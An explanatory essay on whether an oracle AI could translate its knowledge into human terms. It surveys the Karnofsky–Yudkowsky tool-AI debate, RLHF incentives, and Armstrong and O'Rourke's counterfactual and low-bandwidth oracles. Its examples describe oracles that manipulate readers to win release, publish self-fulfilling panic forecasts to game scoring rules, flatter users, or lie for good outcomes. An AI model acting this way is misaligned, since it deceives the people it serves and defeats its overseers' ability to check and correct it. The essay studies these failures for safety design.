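# Whether an oracle AI could be trusted to put its knowledge into human terms

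## What an oracle AI is and why its answers need translating

An oracle AI is a proposed kind of advanced artificial intelligence that only answers questions, so it affects the world only through what people do with its answers. Most writers on the subject imagine a system far more capable than any human expert, since one that knew no more than its users would have little to tell them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI", according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as "an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions". They saw no strong reason for machine intelligence to stop at the human level, and they feared that a system well beyond it would have great power to steer the future according to goals that might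 be flawed. Making such goals safe in general had proved harder than expected, and a system that only answers questions looked like a more manageable problem. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the oracle alongside other designs, which he calls castes. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, briefly defines them. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts independently in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the tool AI, which calculates and displays options for a person to use and has no goal of its own.

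If a city has bad traffic, an oracle returns a plan when someone asks how to reduce the jams. A genie retimes the traffic lights on command, then stops. A sovereign notices the jams, decides they need attention and continues to manage them. A tool lists possible light timings with the predicted delay for each and leaves the choice to an engineer.

The line between oracles and other kinds of AI is not sharp. A pocket calculator is already an oracle, superhuman within a very narrow field. Bostrom allows that an oracle could be either a tool or an agent (a system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal) whose only permitted action is to answer. He also thinks that each caste could more or less emulate the others. For example, if people ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions and follow them exactly, the oracle does a genie's work through them.

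Restricting an AI to answering questions also doesn't remove its goals. Grace quotes an old reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, to people who suppose that a question-answerer would not want anything: "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to choose what to learn, which lines of thought to pursue and which of an enormous number of possible answers to give. On this view, a good oracle does a great deal of directed search, even if it outputs only a paragraph of text.

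### What people keep, and what they need in order to keep it

The design is attractive because people keep the decisions, and nothing gets built, sold or switched off until a person agrees. Grace sorts the castes by how far a system acts on its own preferences and how far people have a continuing say in what it does. An oracle leaves people a large say. Bostrom makes the related point that anyone who plans to confine a genie behind heavy physical barriers might do better to deny it access to the world in the first place and ask it for blueprints.

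This arrangement requires someone to be present to ask and to consent, and the work could become very slow if that person had to understand every internal decision. Grace thinks such drawbacks, even when they are small next to the value of avoiding a catastrophe, may leave closely supervised systems unable to compete with autonomous ones. An oracle that works exactly as its builders intended can also serve a user with bad aims, and giving better answers would not reduce that danger.

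A more basic difficulty is that the person at the controls may not understand what the system plans to do. Grace raises this about genies that describe their actions before taking them. Suppose such a system has slightly misunderstood human values and its plan would end badly. The future it describes is too large and complicated to convey fully to a human in a short conversation, so the system has to summarise heavily. The flaw is probably subtle, because the system has most of human values right. To reveal it, the system would have to point out the troubling detail, which requires it to suspect already that the detail would trouble people. Grace concludes that a preview helps when the system knows of features that might bother people but is unsure whether they would, and helps little when the system is wrong about human values without knowing how.

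The same reasoning applies even more strongly to oracles, because an oracle produces only answers. If nobody can understand a blueprint it provides, the owner must either ignore it or build it on trust. Building it on trust means the machine has made the decision, even though a person formally approved it.

### A true answer that nobody can use

Suppose someone asks an oracle AI who won an election, and it replies with a list of atomic positions. Every entry may be correct, and in a sense the list even contains the winner's name, since the arrangement of atoms determines where the ink lies on each ballot paper and what the returning officer reads out. But the Earth holds roughly 10^50 atoms, and no entry is labelled "ballot" or "candidate", so the person who asked can't tell who won.

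The missing step is a translation from one ontology to another. AI researchers use "ontology" to mean the set of concepts a person or system uses to represent the world. People represent an election in terms of voters, votes and victory, but an oracle might represent the same events in terms of particles or statistical regularities that no one has named. The translation problem is the difficulty of turning what such a system knows into answers that are true and that people can understand.

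In the election example, people already have the concept they need, so the oracle could simply name the winner. But the person asking may have wanted to know whether the result would hold up in court, or whether the losing side would accept it, and "the incumbent wins" answers neither question. Any answer that fits on a page leaves out nearly all the knowledge behind it, and the oracle chooses what to leave out. When people have no ready concept for what it knows, the oracle must also choose which familiar ideas come close enough, and how much error to accept in exchange for being understood. It could mislead people through these choices even if every sentence in its answer were defensible.

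### Three ways for an answer to fail

Whether people could trust an oracle's translation depends on three separate questions.

An oracle AI might be unable to put some of its knowledge in human terms, even if it is honest and wants to explain. Parents face a similar problem when a four-year-old asks why the family has to move house. The fixed rate on their mortgage has ended and the new payments are too high, but nothing they can say is both accurate and within the child's grasp. "The house got too expensive" is about the best they can do, and the child may well think somebody raised the price of the house. Years of schooling will close this gap for the child, but it is unclear whether any equivalent schooling exists for adults faced with a superhuman system.

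*Will the system's answers reflect its knowledge or what people will accept?* A customer in a clothes shop asks whether a coat suits him. The assistant can see that it doesn't, but she works on commission, so she tells him it looks wonderful. She could easily express what she knows, but she earns more by saying something else.

*Could people tell the difference?* When a mechanic says that a gearbox needs replacing, the driver can't tell whether the mechanic is honest. An honest mechanic and a dishonest one would say the same thing, point at the same worn part and present the same bill, and the car would run well afterwards either way. But when a locksmith reads out the combination of a safe, the owner can check it by trying to open the door, without having to trust the locksmith or know how he found the number.

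These failures can occur separately, and fixing one may not fix the others. The parents' explanation falls short even though it isn't dishonest. The driver may have met an honest mechanic and still have no good reason to trust him. An oracle could be useless despite being perfectly truthful, or it could sound fluent because it has learned what its listeners like to hear. As the locksmith's case shows, people can sometimes rely on an answer they don't understand if they can check it, though they learn from the check only that this combination opens this safe.

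### What it means for a model to know something it does not say

The coat example assumes that the assistant thinks one thing and says another. Making a comparable claim about an AI system requires some technical concepts.

Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A language model begins by converting each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A layer of the network multiplies those numbers by fixed coefficients, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, and the next layer then does the same to the result. In its plainest form a layer computes

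h′ = f(Wh + b)

where h is the list coming in, h′ is the list going out, W and b hold the coefficients, and f is a function such as "replace any negative number with zero". A single unit with coefficients 0.5 and −1, and with b at zero, turns the inputs 3 and 1 into 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. It turns the inputs 1 and 3 into 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, which f then replaces with zero. Real language models add further steps, notably one that passes information between the words of a text, but the principle carries over.

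The numbers in h and h′ are the network's activations. The network computes new activations for every input, while the coefficients, or weights, stay fixed after training. No programmer assigns a meaning to any of these numbers. Training sets the weights through a vast number of small corrections, and what the network comes to represent about the world is usually spread across many activations. An oracle of this kind would therefore always have to translate lists of numbers into sentences. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning in words before they answer, but the network computes those words from its activations too, and they might not match the rest of what it computed.

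In the sense that matters for oracles, a model "knows" something when its activations carry the information and later steps of its processing use it, whether or not it appears in the answer. This is called latent knowledge. The term implies nothing about whether the model is conscious or has beliefs as people experience them.

Suppose a user writes that 17 times 6 is 112 and asks a model to confirm it, and the model agrees. The model may never have worked out the product and simply made a mistake. Or its activations may have carried 102, and it would have given that answer if the user hadn't suggested one, but the user's figure led it to agree. The reply is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an investigator has to examine the activations, or ask again without the user's figure and see whether the answer changes.

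### How training on human feedback works

Ordinary training methods could produce a network that represents 102 internally but outputs agreement with 112. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. This model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions, so they train it further on human feedback, adjusting it so that its answers earn higher ratings from people, or from a second model that predicts those ratings.

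In the common version the model writes two answers to the same question, A and B, and a person marks the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developers fit the second model, known as a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They fit it so that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean an even chance that the person prefers A. A one-point lead for A means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. The developers then gradually adjust the first model's weights so that it favours answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

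The formula has no term for truth, which affects the score only through the people who compare the answers, and only as far as they can recognise it. A rater who can multiply will mark down 112. When the model knows more about a question than its raters do, the score can reflect only what looks right to them. A system that says what a person would conclude from the visible evidence, which theorists call a human simulator, may then score as well as one that tells the truth, or better. Developers can also use rewards that don't depend on human opinion, as when a program checks the answer to a sum or runs a piece of code, but these work only where somebody can write the check.

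### Oracles and the systems of 2026

A large part of what people do with AI already resembles consulting an oracle. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT, its AI assistant, each week by late September. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* sorts messages by purpose. "Asking" means seeking information or clarification, "doing" means wanting the model to produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" means sharing views or feelings without wanting either. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University digest of a 2025 usage study, gives the shares as 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing.

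At work, people are more than twice as likely as elsewhere to want a task done. These figures come from individual accounts and leave out company plans and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they probably understate how often people want tasks done. Agents have also spread quickly. Codex and ChatGPT Work, which carries out multi-step tasks, passed 10 million weekly users in July, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). By the end of September the number was above 35 million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

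Assistants and agents share their foundations. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, a post on OpenAI's website, Friar (2026) describes a single investment in model research that supports ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex. In Bostrom's terms, a model can serve as an oracle in a chat window and as a genie when a programmer gives it a task. The agents that OpenAI announced in September, which take on continuing responsibilities, are closer to sovereigns, a label that Grace would apply even to an AI that does an office job and has no wider goals. To make a pure oracle, a developer would therefore have to choose to connect a capable model to nothing but a reader.

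The work of AI agents needs translating as well. Friar reports that OpenAI's research organisation now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. At that ratio, they cannot retrace most of the work themselves and depend heavily on the agents' reports.

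## Arguments about how an oracle or a tool would explain its answers

In 2011 and 2012, a few people argued about what it would take for an AI to report its conclusions to a human reader. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom asked for "informative accuracy". An oracle's answers should be true and should also tell the reader something useful, though these two demands are in tension.

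### Truth, simplicity and the reader

Suppose a town council asks an oracle whether a new bypass will reduce traffic in the centre. The true answer depends on fuel prices, on whether a supermarket opens beside the new road and on where the council thinks the centre ends. If the designers put too much weight on truthfulness, the oracle can always answer "undetermined", since nobody will ever prove that answer wrong. If they put too much weight on simplicity, it will give a plain yes or no, and the councillors may build the road because of a "yes" that holds only for the first three years.

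No fixed balance between the two suits every reader. Suppose the oracle earns one point for a correct yes or no, earns nothing for "undetermined" and loses k points for a wrong yes or no. If "yes" has a probability p of being right, then saying it earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

which is better than nothing only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k at 1, the oracle answers whenever it is more than 50% sure. With k at 9 it needs 90%, and with k at 99 it needs 99%, which few questions about a town's future will reach. With k at zero it always answers, even when it might as well toss a coin. A councillor looking for a theme for a speech can live with 60%, but an engineer about to demolish a row of houses can't, so the designers would have to know who is asking and why.

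Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered asking for probabilities. An oracle that replies "70%" doesn't have to choose between false confidence and silence, and each reader can decide what level of risk to accept. After a few hundred forecasts, people can check whether the events it rated at 70% happened about seven times in ten. But each probability is attached to a statement, and somebody still has to settle what that statement means. "Reduces traffic" could refer to the number of vehicles or to the time people spend in queues, and the oracle's own ontology might contain nothing that matches either. A bare probability also gives no reasons, so a council that wanted to raise 70% to 90% wouldn't learn from it what to change.

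An oracle could instead warn its reader that "the answer will confuse you", but to do so it must predict how that reader will understand the answer. An account of river levels that baffles a mayor may be clear to a hydrologist, so the oracle needs a model of the particular reader. It could also use that model to mislead. If it can predict that the phrase "a hundred-year flood" will make the mayor think the town is safe for a century, it can avoid the phrase or choose it deliberately.

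### A second AI as interpreter

One way to keep knowledge of people out of the oracle would be to let it answer in any form and have a separate AI put the answers into plain language. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that such an interpreter would not improve security. It would need much of the oracle's knowledge to understand the answers, and it would have to anticipate how people will interpret its words, so it would combine the two abilities the design was meant to separate. Builders who knew how to make the interpreter translate faithfully could have made the oracle explain its answers faithfully in the first place.

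A court that doubts an interpreter can hire another person who speaks both languages. Nobody speaks the oracle's language, so people couldn't tell an accurate translation from a smooth but false one. In the comments under Armstrong's 2012 post *Tools versus agents*, one reader proposed a chain of monitors in which people would watch a modest AI, which would watch a stronger one, and so on. This might help by narrowing the gap between each monitor and the system it watches. But the weaker system at each link still has to tell good accounts of the stronger one from bad ones, and the people at the bottom see only what gets through every translation above them.

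### Questions that need less explanation

The 2012 paper also advises people to prefer questions whose answers they can check, reverse or understand. An oracle that factorises 8,051 into 83 and 97 doesn't have to explain how, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers. In harder mathematics, the oracle can give a formal proof, which a computer can check line by line. A city can try new timings for its traffic lights and restore the old ones if the jams get worse, even if no engineer knows why the new timings should have worked. If an oracle designs a pump, a mechanical engineer can go through the design part by part before anyone builds it.

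This advice makes translation less important but no easier. It also excludes much of what people would most want from a superhuman adviser. For example, it takes decades to find out whether a pension reform worked, and a government can't easily undo it for people who have already retired. If experts also can't follow the reasoning behind the reform, people have only the oracle's summary to go on.

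### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky thought that writers on oracles had started from the wrong kind of machine. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where Yudkowsky worked. One of his objections, which a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents.

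Karnofsky defined a tool and an agent by their instructions. A tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given existing data. It then summarises the calculation in a user-friendly way, including what the action is, what it would probably lead to along the way and which other actions also score well. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky's model for the tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again.

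Karnofsky knew of two kinds of oracle from earlier discussions. One was a hostile AI in a box, which people would have to control by force. The other had a carefully designed utility function (a numerical score that a system tries to maximize) that left it "wishing" to answer helpfully. His tool was neither hostile nor "wishing" to help, because it had no overarching score to pursue.

Karnofsky sketched such a program in his emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had been defending the institute's work (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The program reads the user's request and uses it to build a measure of how good any outcome would be for that user. It then goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, scores that outcome, and keeps the action with the best score so far. After checking every action, it passes the best one to a function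 called "report".

Karnofsky pictured this last function as an interface like the one in Google Maps. It would break the action into its parts and display predictions for different times and assumptions. He thought only the prediction function would have to exceed the abilities of existing people and computers, so he treated explanation as a problem that programmers already knew how to solve.

Karnofsky expected no trickery because of how the two steps work. Suppose three routes take 31, 34 and 40 minutes. The first step picks the 31-minute route and the second draws it on a map, and the program gains nothing if the driver takes it. The program could rank the wrong route first if it had the wrong destination or missed a road closure, but such an error wouldn't push the driver towards any particular belief. Karnofsky expected a general AI of this type to give people a transparent view of its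 reasoning, which they could use to test ideas before letting any machine act on them.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew how to build four components of the sketch. The program has to understand what the user wants, model the world, find a good plan without examining every possible one, and explain the plan to the user. He called these components "magical", his technical term for parts whose workings no one has yet described.

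The third component affects the fourth. Even Google Maps can't check every route, and a fast search method may guarantee only that its route is no longer than a known multiple of the best route's length. Yudkowsky's other example is Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and about 15 more to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20. When he wrote, there was still no practical way to compute the shortest solution for every position, even though anyone can count the moves in a given solution. For broader problems, he argued, the answer would depend partly on what was easy to invent with the AI's methods. A complete explanation of why the AI chose a plan would then have to include the fact that its search happened to find that plan and missed others. A government choosing an energy policy might want to know this, although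 a driver can ignore it.

Yudkowsky's objection to the report step begins with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In his example, the machine recommends a pawn move as the only way for a player to avoid losing. The full explanation is a search tree with billions of sequences of moves, each ending in a position with a numerical rating. At about 35 legal moves per position, looking three moves ahead for each side produces 35^6 sequences, or roughly 1.8 billion. Nobody can read that many, and a player who did still wouldn't know why one final position was rated higher than another.

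He then imagined an oracle that supplies a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. In his example, people couldn't confirm even that the protein would fold into the predicted shape, let alone cure anyone. This conflates two difficulties. A laboratory can make a protein and examine its structure without following the reasoning that led to it, so people might still test the claim about its shape. Testing whether the protein cures cancer safely would take long clinical trials, and the doctors who plan those trials would want to know how it is supposed to work.

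Armstrong reached a similar view in *Tools versus agents*. He pointed out that an efficient plan will consist of instructions to run an algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and send a certain email to a politician, or of a long sequence of commands to type, with no heading such as "cure all diseases". People can't judge those instructions directly, so they have to judge the summary. Armstrong concluded that "the summary ability is nearly the entirety of the problem".

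### What should an explanation aim at?

After a dozen answers that they have to take on faith, people might tell the designers to make every plan understandable. The program would then need a way to choose among possible explanations. Yudkowsky's version is to model the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs will match the world after each explanation, and select on that basis. More generally, the program picks

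e* = the explanation e with the highest value of V(what happens after the reader sees e)

where V is the designers' measure of success. Yudkowsky considered three candidates for V, and each goes wrong in its own way.

Giving an oracle the goal of producing accurate beliefs in its user is dangerous, although it seems the obvious choice for a machine that exists to inform people. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from Viliam_Bur, a commenter on LessWrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will die soon, that nothing can prevent it and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that he will kill himself on reading this, which would get rid of the disease at no cost and make the forecast true.

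The forecast was accurate because the patient read it. A score that compares a statement with later events doesn't measure whether the statement caused them. (Proposals for counterfactual oracles try to prevent this influence by scoring only answers that nobody reads.) The example also depends on a request for the lowest cost, so scoring for accuracy isn't the only problem, but it wouldn't penalize the reply.

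Even without self-fulfilling forecasts, the designers would have to decide which of the user's beliefs matter. A user who learns five hundred facts about the colour of the city's buses has more accurate beliefs than before but still doesn't know whether the bus plan will bankrupt the city. The program must also locate the user's beliefs in its own model of the world, which may not represent him as having beliefs at all. Yudkowsky thought that, for such reasons, a planning oracle and an agent would be much more alike internally than their outward behaviour suggests.

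**Good outcomes.** Designers could instead score an explanation by what happens once people act on it. A false explanation can then score higher than a true one. Suppose a river will rise by two metres, enough to drown people in their basements, but the residents will leave only if they expect four. A program that chooses the explanation with the best outcome will report four. Some people would forgive this lie, but it takes away the decision that the oracle was supposed to leave to the residents. And if the program's measure of a good outcome is slightly wrong, the residents can't discover the flaw from an explanation chosen to make them act.

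If V measures how pleased the reader is, the program has an incentive to persuade people to take drugs, as in Yudkowsky's example. A less extreme system could tell every inventor that their invention is brilliant.

Armstrong also considered requiring that people in the future agree the summary was good. He noticed that the best way to meet this requirement might be to change those people. A plan to take over the world and rewire human minds until they approved would meet it perfectly, and the program could label the plan "cure all humans". If the requirement is instead a supposedly objective definition of a good summary, whoever writes it may forget something, such as the value of people running their own lives, and a summary could then meet the definition without mentioning its loss.

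Nobody can pick the right one of these criteria by inspecting results. A driver can see when Google Maps proposes a bad route and change the settings, but Armstrong argued that designers can't show people rival summaries and ask which is best, because the people don't know what is being summarised. The designers could train the program on small problems whose full answers people understand, and then spot-check some of the large ones. He considered this better than leaving an agent free, but not strong protection, since a summariser that does well on small problems might still fail on a plan that affects the whole future.

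### Where the objections apply

Yudkowsky and Armstrong are on their strongest ground when a program chooses its explanation by predicting the effect on the reader. Karnofsky's map works differently. It follows a fixed rule, which can be written as

d = g(A, predictions)

where A is the chosen action, d is the display and g is a procedure that the programmers wrote in advance. The rule draws a blue line along whichever roads the route uses, and it would draw the line the same way for a terrible route. No step compares several drawings to see which one the driver will accept. Such a display still leaves things out, but it leaves out the same things every time. Drivers soon learn that the map doesn't show potholes.

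Deep Blue is a weaker example than it first appears, for the same reason. Chess programs commonly display the line of play they expect, with a rating of the final position. A player who doubts the advice can enter a different move and see how the program would reply. She sees only a small part of the search tree and may not understand the rating, but she can explore the tree herself, and the program doesn't need a theory of what will convince her.

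How reassuring this is depends on whether a suitable fixed display exists. A map works for roads because roads have positions on the ground and people already knew how to read maps before computers drew them. A ten-year plan to reform a health service has no comparable picture. Programmers could display predicted costs and deaths for each year, but the plan might do its worst damage to something they hadn't thought to plot, such as people's willingness to see a doctor. Adding a chart for every consequence would bring back the problem of the unreadable list of atoms. To cover more than a few narrow subjects, the tool would itself have to choose what to mention, and its designers would need a standard for that choice.

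A fixed display also doesn't guarantee that the plan it shows is free of persuasion. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection noticed that the prediction function could predict either what would happen if people carried out plan A or what would happen if the program put plan A on the screen. In the first case, persuasiveness doesn't improve a plan's score, because the prediction assumes that people follow the plan. In the second, a plan that people would reject scores badly however good it is, so the search favours plans that people will accept.

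Armstrong's argument about murderous plans relies on the second kind of prediction. If a plan told people to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on, they would become suspicious after the first few deaths and stop, so the plan would fail and wouldn't rank first. The top-ranked plans would be ones that people won't stop until it is too late, and Armstrong expected most of them to be plans that people would never want to stop. A harmful plan could therefore rank first only if it appealed to people. Karnofsky's two-step definition doesn't specify which kind of prediction a tool makes, and his claim that a tool has no reason to mislead depends on which kind it is.

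Language models don't fit the map model well, because they write their explanations in ordinary sentences, with no fixed rule for what to mention. A language model may never calculate, while it answers, what its reader will believe, but training on human feedback has already applied a similar selection, using people's approval instead of V as the criterion. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies more directly to a language model than to a route planner, even though he had in mind a program that explicitly plans its explanations.

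### Why tools tend to become agents

Tallinn had raised a different problem in the 2011 emails. Anyone with a working tool could add a short loop that repeatedly queries it for the best action and carries out the answer. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably easy but doubted that anyone sensible would want to do it. In his 2012 critique, he argued that people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, since practically all existing software could run as a tool.

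Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky was considering only the software people notice. A computer reallocates memory without its owner's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input. Programmers design software to ask for human advice when doing so is worth the trouble, which it usually isn't.

The writer Gwern Branwen developed this into an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The argument starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the system's speed. The same limit applies when someone has to read a program's explanations. If a program takes ten minutes to prepare a plan and a manager takes ten minutes to read the summary, making the program a hundred times faster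 cuts the total from twenty minutes to just over ten. The firm can then save much more time only by having the manager read less or by removing her from the process.

Gwern's best example is advanced chess, in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters could win by leaving most of the play to the program and choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, mistakes by the human partner, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings. The human contribution shrank because it had stopped helping, and no one had to decide that machines should be in charge.

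Chess results are clear and quickly show when a human partner is making things worse. In medicine or government, a person could be adding little without anyone knowing, or could be preventing a rare disaster that never shows up in the figures. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the change. He also warned that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them.

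He also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to think will often learn more from the same resources. And an agent can always match a tool by only communicating. Karnofsky had partly anticipated this argument. His tool works from fixed data, but it could report that more data would help and explain how to collect them. People could drop particular steps of human review as the tool proved reliable. This would be cautious, but each dropped step would make the tool a little more like an agent.

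Karnofsky (2016) later announced on the website of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he helped to run, that he had changed his mind. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* gives his reasons at length. He had come to think that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He also thought that this method and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made the transparency he had once expected extremely hard to achieve. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. The loss of transparency matters more for the translation problem, because a program that waits for permission protects people less when they can't see why it recommends what it does.

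His original prediction fit the first years of widely used general AI, when people typed questions, models replied, and people decided what to do next. Since then, use has shifted toward agents, as Gwern expected. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) states that most people used its model Claude in conversations a year earlier, but that sessions now increasingly consist of long-running tasks that Claude carries out as an agent. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a similar shift at OpenAI, where researchers from the company and three American universities compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT by counting tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. An agent that works for an hour produces far more tokens than a short chat, so token counts reflect the amount of work better than the number of people who have changed their habits.

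The change has also been uneven across industries. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, which covered its coding agent and the interface through which other companies use its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the times an agent called another program through that interface, while other industries had barely started using agents. Code may have come first partly because it needs so little explanation, since a programmer can run it and see whether it works.

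## Arguments about what an oracle is rewarded for

Whether code passes its tests does not depend on what the programmer expected. A forecast, however, can affect the outcome it predicts, because people act on it before the outcome is known. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts can therefore improve its score by predicting events better or by making them easier to predict.

### When a forecast changes what happens

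Designers can reward forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by stating its honest estimate. Squared error is a common choice. If an oracle AI gives an event a probability q, its penalty is (1 − q)² when the event happens and q² when it doesn't. For an event with a true probability p, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The oracle does best by setting q equal to p, which makes (p − q)² zero. The remaining term, p(1 − p), measures how uncertain the event is. No forecast can reduce it, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event.

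A published forecast can break that condition. Suppose a shaky bank has a 20% chance of failing this month if no forecast appears. If a trusted oracle publishes 20%, some depositors withdraw their money and the chance rises to 40%. The forecast is now wrong, and its average penalty is 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28. Suppose also that two other forecasts would make themselves true. If the oracle publishes 50%, just enough depositors withdraw to make the chance 50%. If it publishes 99%, they all rush to withdraw and the chance becomes 99%. Because both forecasts are accurate, the penalty is only p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. The oracle therefore scores far better by publishing the forecast that causes a panic.

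If developers train the oracle on the scores of published forecasts, they adjust it towards whatever earned the lowest penalty, even if it has nothing against banks and never explicitly reasons about depositors. Checking its record wouldn't expose the problem, because an auditor who looked up a hundred such 99% forecasts would find that about 99 of the banks had failed and conclude that the oracle was excellent.

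*The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, gives a simpler example. A Brazilian footballer who has to predict his team's World Cup result can make sure he is right by predicting defeat and then throwing the game.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for a reward that would remove the incentive to manipulate people, even from an arbitrarily intelligent oracle. They assumed that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would persuade or trick people into releasing it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its reason to manipulate people, but also its reason to answer well.

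Their counterfactual oracle deals with this by occasionally hiding an answer. On a small, random share of occasions, which they call erasures, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the event and scores the answer against it. On every other occasion the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it has to predict, S is a proper scoring rule (here, higher is better), and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. If an erasure has probability e, the average reward is

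e × (average of S when nobody reads o) + (1 − e) × 0

The answer's effects on its readers change only the part multiplied by zero. In the other part nobody has read the answer, so F doesn't depend on the answer and the oracle does best by being honest. The best answer is the same whatever the size of e. In the bank example the oracle would say 20%.

But once people read that 20%, the true figure becomes 40%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that was heading for a profit of 6, and was predicted to make 6, therefore made 7.8. The network learned only from unread predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the predictions people read.

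The forecast that would have come true after publication was 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. A counterfactual oracle isn't rewarded for finding that number. This may suit a regulator who wants to know how weak the bank was before the forecast was published, but an investor would want to know what will happen now. The experiment illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test safety, because such a simple network couldn't have manipulated anyone.

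The design also requires that the oracle be unable to tell in advance whether its answer will be erased. Otherwise it would have no reason to answer well when people are going to read the answer. The automatic scorer must be impossible to manipulate, and it needs a result to compare the answer with. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment after the answer is erased. People also can't ask a second oracle to replace an erased answer, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they had read the second one's reply.

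### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". The list doesn't include an answer that would get the oracle released. To find out which of ten shares will do best next week, people could give it a reward of (10 − r)/9, where r is the rank of the share it picks. The reward is then 1 for picking the best share and 0 for picking the worst.

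If people write the list of possible answers in their own words, they can understand any answer the oracle picks. This avoids most of the translation problem, but only by limiting what the oracle can tell them. A choice among 32 answers carries at most five bits of information, and the list can't contain an idea that nobody has had.

People also read these answers before the outcome is clear, so self-fulfilling forecasts become possible again. If investors buy whatever share the oracle names, the oracle can make an unlikely winner likely by naming it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing, but people would have to recognise such questions in advance.

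Longer answers bring back the original danger. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers and people ask two oracles for five bits each. They are safe if they can check the first half before requesting the second. If they can't, two halves that are harmless alone may combine into a harmful message. For the same reason, an oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer. Otherwise, a single oracle could spread such a message over several replies.

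Some questions, such as which research project to fund, have no obvious right answer even in hindsight. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice alongside a random one and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. They allow this comparison to be entirely subjective. That lets people ask the oracle many more questions, but it also rewards the oracle for picking projects that impress the judges.

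### Why explanations need a different reward

An explanation is useful only through its effect on a reader, whereas a forecast is right or wrong even if nobody reads it. Suppose designers want the oracle to explain why the bank is fragile, and they score each explanation by how well the reader understands the bank afterwards. If they use this score in the counterfactual formula, the oracle has no incentive to explain clearly. In an erasure there is no reader, so a clear account and gibberish get the same reward. When there is a reader, the reward is zero. Rewarding the oracle when someone reads its explanation would again give it a reason to influence people, whichever of Yudkowsky's three objectives for an explanation the designers chose.

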